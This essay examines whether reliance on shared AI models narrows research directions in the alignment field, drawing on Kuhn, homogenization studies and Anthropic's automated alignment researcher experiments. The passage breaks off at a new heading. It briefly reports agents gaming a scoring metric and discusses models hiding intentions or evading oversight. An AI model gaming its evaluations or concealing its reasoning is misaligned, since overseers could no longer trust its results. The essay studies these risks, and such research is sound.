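# Whether AI-driven convergence helps or harms a preparadigmatic alignment field

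## What is the dispute, and what does it mean to call alignment preparadigmatic?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the field's central concern to at least 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they really want. A system can learn to pursue whatever its training rewarded instead of what its developers intended, and a capable one might do so while appearing to behave well. Researchers have come up with dozens of responses, from training models on human ratings to working out a mathematical theory of what an agent is. Each of these research programmes is called an agenda, and each has its own account of the problem and its own methods.

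More and more alignment research now passes through AI models. Suppose that researchers at four labs independently ask a leading model what they should work on next. The models come from different companies but learned from much the same text, and the four lists overlap heavily, with suggestions such as tests for deception or tools that read a model's internal activity. Each researcher picks something near the top, and a year later the four labs are working on nearly the same thing. Sometimes no person makes the choice. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that act as alignment researchers and look for ways to train out failures such as deception.

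Critics fear that AI-driven convergence, meaning a fall in the variety of directions a field pursues, is particularly bad for alignment. They argue that the field has no settled foundations, so nobody knows which agenda is right, and that a common source of advice will draw people and money to the same few agendas and leave unusual ones without support. Some defenders reply that convergence is often a result of progress, because people find out which directions are promising and pursue them. Others point out that models draw on far more literature than any one person can read, so they can show researchers ideas from outside their own lab or subcommunity.

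### Competing schools before a paradigm

A field without settled foundations is usually called "preparadigmatic". The term comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. In Kuhn's narrower sense, a paradigm is a problem solved so impressively that other scientists model their own work on the solution and adopt its concepts, methods and standards. Kuhn calls the work that follows "normal science" and compares it to puzzle-solving, because scientists know roughly what a solution will look like.

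Before a field has a paradigm, it has rival schools that differ in their procedures and theories, and sometimes in their basic picture of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that these schools spend much of their energy arguing with each other over fundamentals. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025), a critique of how computer scientists borrowed Kuhn's vocabulary, quotes his description of such a period as marked by "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution".

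Kuhn's best-known example, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. There were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. One group took attraction and charging by friction as the basic facts, explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through some materials. Most of these people read each other's work and all of them did real experiments, but they disagreed about which observations a theory had to explain. Early compilers of electrical facts almost never recorded that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical. The way people frame a problem determines what they count as a question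 and as an answer.

The deadlock broke when several members of the fluid school tried to bottle the fluid and produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin won over most of the field by explaining how the jar worked, although his theory still could not account for why negatively charged bodies repel each other.

In Kuhn's account, a researcher without a paradigm needs some prior body of belief to decide what is worth looking at. Kuhn's possible sources for it include a current metaphysics, another science, and "personal and historical accident". A widely used AI model is a new possible source, and unlike accident, it may not lead researchers in different directions. But a shared starting point does not guarantee that researchers will reach the same conclusions. The electricians all drew on one mechanical philosophy of matter in motion, the common scientific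 outlook of their day, and still split into quarrelling schools.

### How alignment researchers differ about the problem

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, records what each agenda assumes, and some of the agendas have very little in common.

The largest agenda is iterative alignment, in which developers adjust a model by optimising its outputs. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it. In the review's summary, the case for it assumes, among other things, that progress will be fairly smooth, that deceiving people will be hard for a model without practice, and that training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour. Agent foundations researchers think nobody yet has a clear enough idea of agency or optimisation to say what it would mean for a very powerful system to be aligned, so they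 look for definitions and impossibility results before they look for methods. Aligning to context has about five full-time researchers, who think much of the field wrongly assumes that human values can practically be separated from the practices people live by and written down as goals or rules for a machine.

If a new training method halved a model's rate of deception on a standard test, researchers in iterative alignment would count that as clear progress. An agent-foundations researcher would probably ask why the result should hold for a system much smarter than the test's designers, and someone aligning to context might say that the test encodes the wrong idea of what people value. Schools that disagree about what counts as a problem or a solution will "talk through each other", as Kuhn put it, because each does well by its own criteria. The number of researchers behind an agenda is also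 a poor guide to its merit. Aligning to context counts as unconventional because few researchers, funders or papers currently support it, whether or not it is right.

The disagreement extends to what "alignment" means. In the position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) ask anyone who uses the term to specify what they are aligning and to what. They find three ideals in the literature.

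- **Task Reliability.** A system is aligned if it does what we want it to do. The thing to align is behaviour that developers can measure, and the standard is the developers' intentions.
- **Social Judiciousness.** A system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. A recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can pass the test of Task Reliability and fail this one.
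- **Takeover Avoidance.** A system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. The concern here is the target that some future, very capable system pursues, perhaps covertly.

Jha and colleagues go further and claim that these ideals compete. Their clearest case is work to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods with confidence. A researcher worried about misinformation wants models to hallucinate less, but one worried about takeover may object to this work unless it comes with specific safeguards, because it makes the system more competent and may therefore make it better at getting around oversight. Similarly, training a model until its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable improves its visible behaviour but may teach it to hide its intentions.

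Jha and colleagues accept that some alignment work serves all of the ideals. For example, filtering dangerous material out of training data can serve both Takeover Avoidance and Social Judiciousness with little loss of reliability. But they argue that nobody has made a positive case that most alignment work does this, and that even outside audits can go wrong if the auditor checks for self-replication when the public was concerned about demographic bias. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to later experiments to test how often reducing hallucination actually increases a model's capacity to scheme. The paper therefore makes a good case that the ideals can conflict, but leaves open how much of the field's work is in conflict. Two other papers support the looser point that the vocabulary is unsettled. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds no agreed meaning for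 "value alignment", and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds subfields that share terms but differ in motivation and scope.

### Does the label fit?

People who call alignment preparadigmatic usually mean that it lacks any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short entry on the problems that the agent-foundations group Dovetail works on, defines the term this way and adds that people broadly agree on the cluster of problems that need a paradigm.

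Standards of evidence look unsettled too. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. This is weak support for calling alignment preparadigmatic, because with ten papers and one coder the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%, and a field with a paradigm can still neglect replication.

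People object to calling alignment preparadigmatic for several reasons. Some alignment researchers distrust Kuhn's scheme because most of the evidence for it comes from the case studies in his own book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stephen Toulmin's argument that scientists revise their basic ideas far more often, and less dramatically, than Kuhn supposed. It also gives the counterexample of the discovery of DNA's structure, which transformed biology without a preceding crisis. According to the same entry, the idea of a pre-paradigm stage appealed to researchers in young disciplines who wanted recognition and funding, though Kuhn did little to promote this extension of his views and sometimes doubted it. A few people in alignment similarly suspect that the label gives others in their field an excuse to dismiss existing work without reading it.

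Another group thinks engineering is the better comparison. Physicists before a paradigm could disagree about what it means to explain something, whereas alignment researchers want to build a particular thing, a powerful AI system that is good for people, and are mainly confused about how. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the view of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering as increasingly popular, though it presents the trend as regrettable and favors counting any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. Navaie's use of the engineering view shows a real difficulty with it. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but Navaie takes that figure only as an inspiration, because alignment lacks both the record of past failures and the well-defined failure modes that would make such a number meaningful. If Jha and colleagues are right, agreement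 about ends is also doubtful. It probably exists among people who worry about takeover but not outside that group.

One compromise is that only parts of the field fit Kuhn's scheme. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, contrasts practical, engineering-minded strands of alignment with questions that remain under-theorised, such as how competing stakeholders set the objectives. Some researchers would apply the scheme to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, where there are real systems to experiment on, but would hesitate to apply it to alignment as a whole.

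Kuhn's later thinking favours the compromise. In a postscript to the 1970 edition, he conceded that pre-paradigm schools have paradigms of their own, and that the kind of paradigm changes as a field matures. He also insisted that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners before it governs a subject matter. If people with three different aims share the word "alignment", there is little reason to expect one school to win them all over, or to treat their failure to agree as immaturity. The critics' worry about AI models doesn't depend on the full Kuhnian story. It requires only that researchers in some important parts of the field lack an agreed way to tell a good direction from a bad one, and none of these objections does much to weaken that claim.

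### Three causes of convergence

The four labs may have ended up on the same topic because someone published a result strong enough to persuade researchers who disagree about most other things. They may also share incentives. Arb Research lists most of the industry as funders of iterative alignment, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites a critic who complains that financial motives often turn alignment work into product development. Researchers who follow the same salaries and publication venues will converge on the same topics even if they never use a chatbot.

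The remaining cause is a shared prior, meaning the leanings that models have in common before they see new evidence on a question. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews earlier warnings about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on one model and their choices become correlated. Applied to science, these accounts predict that researchers' analytical choices will become more alike as they rely more on the same model. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) suggests that the leanings come from the training text, which is largely mainstream, English-language academic work, so agents will tend to favour well-known methods and highly cited papers. Switching to another company's model may not help much. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which people's writing grew more alike even when they used models from different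 companies, though findings about writing style may not carry over to research agendas.

The dispute is about AI-driven convergence, which is convergence caused by this reliance on the same or similar models. Hardly anyone objects when researchers converge because of good evidence. Incentives caused convergence long before language models existed, and funders can change them. A shared prior is harder to notice. Four researchers who receive the same advice may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, when any mistakes in it are correlated errors, meaning that they have a common cause. Such errors could last for years in the parts of alignment that lack an agreed test, because a bad direction would soon fail one.

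Defenders can fairly answer that a model's leanings are partly based on evidence, since the literature behind them contains a great deal of it. But that literature also reflects decades of funding and fashion, and a model passes on all these influences together, which makes them hard to separate in practice. The useful question is whether the four labs would have converged on the same published results, with the same funders, if each had worked without a model or with a very different one.

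Overlap between the lists cannot settle this alone, because answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined a well-known finding that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. It collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and measured how similar two answers look when they express different ideas. Much of the apparent convergence came from answering the same prompt, but not all of it. Pairs of answers in the original study passed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as the pairs that expressed different ideas.

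The effect on variety also depends on whether one counts each researcher's ideas or the whole field's. Suppose each of the four researchers would have thought of three directions alone, with no overlap, for a total of twelve. Each then asks a model and gets the same eight. Every researcher now has more to choose from, but if they drop their own ideas, the total across the labs falls to eight. If they keep their own ideas and add the model's, the total rises to as many as twenty. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of prompts meant to loosen models' creative habits, found the same split among models. Some prompts made individual ideas rarer and more novel, yet the ideas from different companies' models stayed similar. A defender who says that a model gave one researcher more ideas and a critic who says that the field has narrowed may therefore both be right.

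## Do people who use the same models end up with more similar ideas?

On average they do, though the effect in experiments is small. In an early study of creative writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared stories by people who had help from GPT-4 with stories by people who worked alone. Readers rated the assisted stories as more creative, but those stories also resembled each other more. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites two similar results from 2024. Ideas that people developed with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from unaided brainstorming, and human-written essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. The essay result is less relevant here because it compares people with a model rather than testing people who use one.

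De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people who create things with AI. They found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The result held up under sensitivity checks, and publication bias did not explain it. *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, reports an effect of d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. Assisted and unassisted work therefore overlap a great deal, and the difference would be hard to see in one small group. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found small improvements in individuals' creative work when they collaborated with AI.

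The loss of variety was larger when the task had a narrow subject than when people could think in almost any direction. If research works the same way, the question "how can we make this model less deceptive?" should produce more overlap than a general request for unusual ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found the effect outside the laboratory, and some evidence that it persists after people stop using AI. They compare it with fixation, the long-known tendency of examples to constrain what people think of next (quoted in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). However, in most studies of this kind a person stays in charge and the AI makes suggestions (*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026), so they tell us less about work that people hand over almost entirely.

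### Do models from different companies give the same answers?

People who consult the same model share an input. If models differ enough, a field could avoid this by using several.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They used an embedding to compare the answers. An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get a similarity score close to 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. In their descriptions of a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases, including "with bold, eye-catching".

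It is unclear how impressive these numbers are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of unrelated answers, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two models had the same idea, although the models' answers were still somewhat more similar than this baseline.

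Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the original paper's description of metaphors about time as two clusters, one of rivers and one of weavers. But they still found little variety. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors they collected, followed by many rarer comparisons. Across twelve topics, the most effective rewordings of the request cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

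A more serious gap is that neither study compares models with people. People have described time as a river since Heraclitus, so models that do the same may just reflect human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot, but did not use them because they suspected that most of them came from language models.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and counted exact matches, which required no embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree prompt. In 28 of the categories, one answer took at least 80% of the total, and models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. Existing records of people's answers to such tasks allowed a comparison in 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated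 in 18 of them. Newer models did not reliably give more varied answers. Answers became more conformist across successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases, while Claude's fifth generation reversed the trend.

This is good evidence that models from different companies share defaults, but it may not apply to research ideas. Unlike a request for the name of a tree, a request for a research idea suggests that the person wants something unusual, and answering it takes thought.

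### What scientists made of AI-generated hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger test on actual research. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and extracted from each the puzzle it addressed, the background, and the authors' hypotheses. After filtering out cases that gave the authors' ideas away, they showed 26 language models only the puzzle and background and asked for hypotheses. Each preprint's authors received five of the models' hypotheses and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and how favourably they would view adopting them. The study received 25,139 valid sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

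Nineteen models answered without working through the problem first, and their hypotheses for a given paper were more alike than those of any other group. Five reasoning models, which do work through the problem first, covered a wider range. Their hypotheses differed from each other's, from those of the non-reasoning models and from the human authors'. Bao and colleagues could not establish whether reasoning models were more or less varied than people. They also found no sign that models from one company agreed more closely than models from different companies, so switching supplier would probably not have given a researcher much more variety.

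This comparison is less vulnerable to the objection about baselines, because all the models answered the same question about the same paper. It still relies on embeddings, so a common writing style could account for some of the similarity among non-reasoning models. The models, which include GPT-4o, o1 and o3, are also old, and reasoning has since become normal in leading systems. The finding that reasoning models gave more varied answers is therefore more relevant to researchers today, and it counts against the simplest version of the critics' worry.

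However, a set of ideas can score well on variety and still leave out a whole kind of idea. All 26 models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, meaning a claim that one thing has no effect on another or no relation to it. Human authors also did so infrequently, but more often than any model, and more often than two systems that searched the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists seldom publish null results, which leaves few of them in the training text.

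The scientists were more willing to adopt a hypothesis that resembled their own ideas, even though they rated such hypotheses as less novel. They also gave an idea's probability of being true about two and a half times as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate the quality of those ideas any lower.

AI hypotheses got their lowest marks for novelty, feasibility and probability in social science. Bao and colleagues explain this by calling social science pluralistic, with competing interpretations and theories that keep changing. A model that reproduces the typical answer in its training text then has no consensus to draw on. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. Social scientists may also mark everything more strictly, which ratings of AI ideas alone cannot rule out.

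Models were poor at predicting which ideas the scientists would like. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists, and the correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any criterion. The models rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale. When asked which of two ideas was better, they picked the scientist's favourite 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed with the order and wording of the question.

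A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, with 62% to 69% accuracy in biology. For comparison, they found that two conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61% of the time. Expert judgments are evidently noisy, and a model that matches them has not necessarily learned to recognise good ideas.

Bao and colleagues also simulated a field whose studies share mistakes. When n studies estimate the same quantity, the field's expected squared error is B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where σ² is the variance of one study's error, ρ is the correlation between studies' errors, and B is their shared bias. Extra studies shrink only the last term. Even with no shared bias, a million studies with ρ = 0.2 have about the same expected error as five independent ones. The simulation assumes that AI increases n but also raises ρ, B and the suppression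 of null results. It finds that the field learns most from a mixture of human and AI work. That result follows largely from the assumptions, and Bao and colleagues present it as an existence proof rather than an estimate.

### Papers and grant proposals

Observational data on scientists are harder to interpret, partly because studies define "AI use" differently. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu et al., *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. It counted a paper as using AI if a classifier detected an AI method in the paper's title or abstract. Only 0.75% of papers qualified. Language models were among the common methods, but most of the period predates them, and the most common methods were older data-analysis techniques such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks.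 A chemist who asked ChatGPT for a research topic and never mentioned it would count as a non-user.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues sampled batches of papers, placed them on an embedding map of science, and took the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers were also more concentrated on a separate measure that doesn't depend on a single outlying paper. The 4.63% difference is between AI papers and other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much.

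Hao and colleagues measured engagement between scientists by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. This happened 22% less often when the earlier work used AI. They interpret this as researchers gathering around the same popular results without responding to one another. But individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

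Selection could explain much of the narrowing. AI methods need a lot of data, and Hao and colleagues found that scientists used them disproportionately on topics with abundant data, while a topic's funding priority and original impact made almost no difference. Topics with little data would therefore be scarce among AI papers even if no scientist had changed topics because of AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation.

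Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a shift in the other direction after the release of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Basic research on proteins with no previous structural information rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Early-stage drug development has shown no such shift so far. The increase in basic research is compatible with the earlier finding, because AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none and researchers followed it. Neither finding is much evidence about a shared prior, since AlphaFold and support vector machines don't advise anyone on what to study.

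Grant proposals bear more directly on the dispute because they describe what researchers intend to do next. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The confidential proposals came from only two universities.

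Qian and colleagues estimated AI use from wording. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite grant abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and recorded how the vocabulary changed. From those changes, they estimated what share of the sentences in each later abstract a language model had modified. They then measured how much each of these abstracts differed from those the same agency had funded a year earlier.

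Abstracts with more AI involvement were less distinctive. Among NSF awards, abstracts with high involvement (the 75th percentile) were about 5 percentile points less distinctive than those with low involvement (the 25th percentile). Among NIH awards, the gap was about 4 percentile points. At the NIH, high involvement was also associated with a funding rate about 4 percentage points higher. In the NSF data, AI involvement was not significantly related to funding.

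Selection is less of a problem here because Qian and colleagues compared each investigator only with themselves. The result can't arise simply because conventional scientists are more inclined to use chatbots, but it could still arise if investigators rely on chatbots more for routine proposals than for unusual ones.

Qian and colleagues also estimated both AI involvement and distinctiveness from the text of the same abstract. If a chatbot describes an unusual project in standard phrases, the abstract may look less distinctive even though the project is the same. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Qian allows that closeness to recent awards could reflect clearer writing and a better fit with what reviewers expect. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani,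 2025) reviews independent evidence that wording does converge, with stylistic variety declining on Reddit and in scientific writing. The embedding that Qian and colleagues used is designed for scientific content, which should reduce the effect of wording but probably doesn't eliminate it. The study provides strong evidence that proposals now read more like recent awards, but weaker evidence that the projects themselves have become more conventional.

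Bao and colleagues also compared 39 million papers in medicine and social science from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but rose sharply after the release. In medicine, the range of topics first grew and then contracted. This matches what they saw in the models' hypotheses, but the argument depends heavily on timing, and other things also changed in those years.

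### Agents that varied their methods

Some of the best evidence against convergence comes from AI agents that carried out whole studies. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the study 20 times, with no memory of its previous attempts.

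These runs differed more than they would have if agents had one preferred way of doing research. Codex varied its methods about as much as human teams did. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 per team in a random sample of 20 human teams. No agent's model exactly matched a human one, but the agents' estimates were close to the human estimates on most outcomes.

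However, the variety was uneven. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and almost never used logistic regression, whereas Claude Code used each in 70%. When combining several survey questions into one scale, both agents departed from human practice in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents tended to pick a more uniform set of questions, while human teams made different choices on theoretical grounds. This looks like a shared prior at a step that required judgement about what to measure.

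A prompt that gave the agents an anti-immigration view changed their choice of methods, but not their overall estimates or conclusions. But when a prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it concluded that the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%, even though its estimates barely changed. A group of agents could therefore use varied methods and still reach the same wrong conclusion if everyone running them wanted that conclusion.

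Critics of AI-driven convergence in alignment worry most about the choice of research question. Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the question, so their experiment tests only whether agents vary in how they answer it. Bao and colleagues came a step closer by asking models for hypotheses, but they too supplied the question.

### How much of this applies to alignment?

None of these studies looked at alignment researchers, and experiments with alignment agents only partly make up for this. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science. Bao and colleagues excluded arXiv, the preprint site where many alignment papers appear, partly because models have trained on so much of it. Models have therefore probably trained on more of the alignment literature than of the preprints in that study. This could make their suggestions better informed, but also closer to what the field already does.

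The result for pluralistic fields seems the most likely to apply to alignment. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, much as social scientists disagree about how to interpret their findings. If Bao and colleagues have the right explanation, models should give better advice within an agenda such as iterative alignment, where developers can measure progress, than on which agenda to pursue. If a lab also let a model choose between proposals, it would have little reason to expect the model to catch bad advice about which agenda to pursue.

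Scientists' preference for ideas like their own may work against convergence. If an agent-foundations researcher and an interpretability researcher get the same eight suggestions, each will probably adopt the ones closest to their existing work, and the two schools will stay apart. That would protect the field's variety but weaken the defenders' argument that models spread ideas between subcommunities. Newcomers may be the first to converge because they don't yet have a research agenda.

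The simulation is harder to apply to alignment because it assumes that researchers already know which quantities they want to estimate. In it, young fields gain more from AI than mature ones do, because they have few studies and each extra one helps. This seems to favour heavy use of AI in alignment, which is a young field. But in the disputed parts of alignment, researchers don't agree on what to estimate, and extra studies can't correct a mistake in the choice of question.

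The size of the average effects is not very reassuring either. If all five people working on one unconventional agenda in a field of 1,000 researchers moved to a popular one, the average similarity of the field's work would hardly change, because pairs that include any of the five make up only about 1% of all pairs of researchers. A loss of variety of a third of a standard deviation, or a drop of 5 percentile points in distinctiveness, could occur whether several agendas of that size disappeared or none did.

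## Do AI agents converge when they do alignment research themselves?

AI agents usually converge unless someone assigns them different research directions, and sometimes they converge even then. In the best-known case, an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic researchers gave copies of the company's model Claude an open alignment problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results with little guidance. An agent that works this way is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

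### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems that are smarter than they are, using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model, in place of the human, teach a stronger one. At worst, the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, but ideally it learns the intended task despite the teacher's mistakes and does much better.

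Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. They scored each training method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (weakly taught student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the judgements right, and the student would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75. A program can calculate the PGR automatically, so weak-to-strong supervision is an outcome-gradable problem.

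For a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace and could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded code for the others to reuse. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

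The comparison slightly favors the agents. They worked far more hours than the two people and could submit unlimited attempts, which let them select methods on the test data and sometimes game the metric. But on mathematics and coding tasks they had not used to develop it, their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47, and the coding score was still double the human baseline, so luck in selecting methods probably explains only a small part of the gap.

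These nine agents had different starting points. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, explains that the researchers suggested interpretability tools to one agent, reweighting the training data to another, and so on. The hints were deliberately vague. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes a hint that does little more than name two techniques to combine.

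Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without hints. According to Anthropic, these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Their PGR was still almost triple the human baseline, or a little below 0.69.

### Measuring the collapse

To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as self-training (where a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, and methods that use the model's internal activity. One of the eleven was "other". At each step they looked at what all the active agents were working on and computed the Shannon entropy of the families:

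H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. Entropy is zero when every agent works in the same family, and it rises as they spread out more evenly.

If nine agents work in nine different families, each family has a 1/9 share and contributes 1/9 × log₂ 9, or about 0.35 bits. The total is 3.17 bits, the maximum for nine agents. If seven agents move to self-training and the other two stay in separate families, self-training contributes 7/9 × log₂(9/7), or 0.28 bits, and the other two families contribute 0.35 each. The total falls to 0.99 bits.

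A team split five to four between two families also has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so you can't tell from the entropy alone whether most of a team chose one family and a few chose others, or the team split into two sizeable groups. Entropy also doesn't measure variety within a family, and it depends on how Claude drew the boundaries between families. These limitations matter less when the drop is large and rapid.

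The agents without hints showed such a drop, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse. Parallel agents concentrate on a few kinds of idea soon after they start. The agents with hints kept working on a wider range of ideas.

### What did the collapse cost?

This result comes close to demonstrating the problem that critics of AI-driven convergence describe. Copies of one model got the same question and converged on the same few approaches, and their results suffered. Defenders can point out that even the team that converged did far better than the human baseline, and that giving each agent a short hint prevented the convergence.

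The remedy took little effort, but people supplied it. When Wen and colleagues instead had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was heavily skewed towards self-training and similar directions, and the agents that worked from it did much worse. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it. The skew was only part of the problem, because some of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice.

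The pool also helps explain why the agents converged. Claude wrote it before there were any scores to copy, so its skew must come from a shared prior rather than from agents crowding into one approach because someone posted a good score on a shared forum.

Shared results probably add to the effect. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 machine-learning experiments run by AI agents, found that the agents explored differently at first, but a common leaderboard then drew them together. Entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as they converged on one underlying model, then rose to about 3.8 when rules reserving some effort for variety made them explore again. Convergence can therefore be temporary, at least when the system includes a way to restore variety.

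It is harder to say how much of the difference in PGR came from variety. Wen and colleagues describe one team of nine for each condition, and the agents within a team read each other's findings, so each condition is closer to one observation than to nine. Chance can matter a lot in such runs. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that the best scores from eight independent runs on one task, with the same model and starting point, ranged from 68.3 to 100. The hints may also have helped because they were good advice. A team in which all nine agents received the same hint would have separated the effect of the advice from that of variety.

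Other tests of research agents give conflicting results on whether variety helps. *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks, found that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. A later version, *FML-bench* (2026), compared six agents on 18 tasks and found that good performance was correlated with early convergence and focused exploration, but not with diverse solutions. Both results are correlations across a handful of agents, and neither is strong enough to rule out the other.

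Another possible harm is that the agents' methods work only in the setting where the agents found them. Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods, which had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the signal they got from the larger model was too weak, and they tested only one idea in one simple way. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models.

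*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to connect this kind of failure with narrowing. In the study, an agent repeatedly edited a program for training or prompting a language model, keeping the edits that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the agent kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, gains on that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests. A remedy that encouraged neglected kinds of change reduced this gap considerably. But it also undid the agent's work whenever the gap grew too wide, so the improvement can't all be credited to variety. No comparable evidence links narrowing to the failure on Sonnet 4.

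### Ten alignment failures

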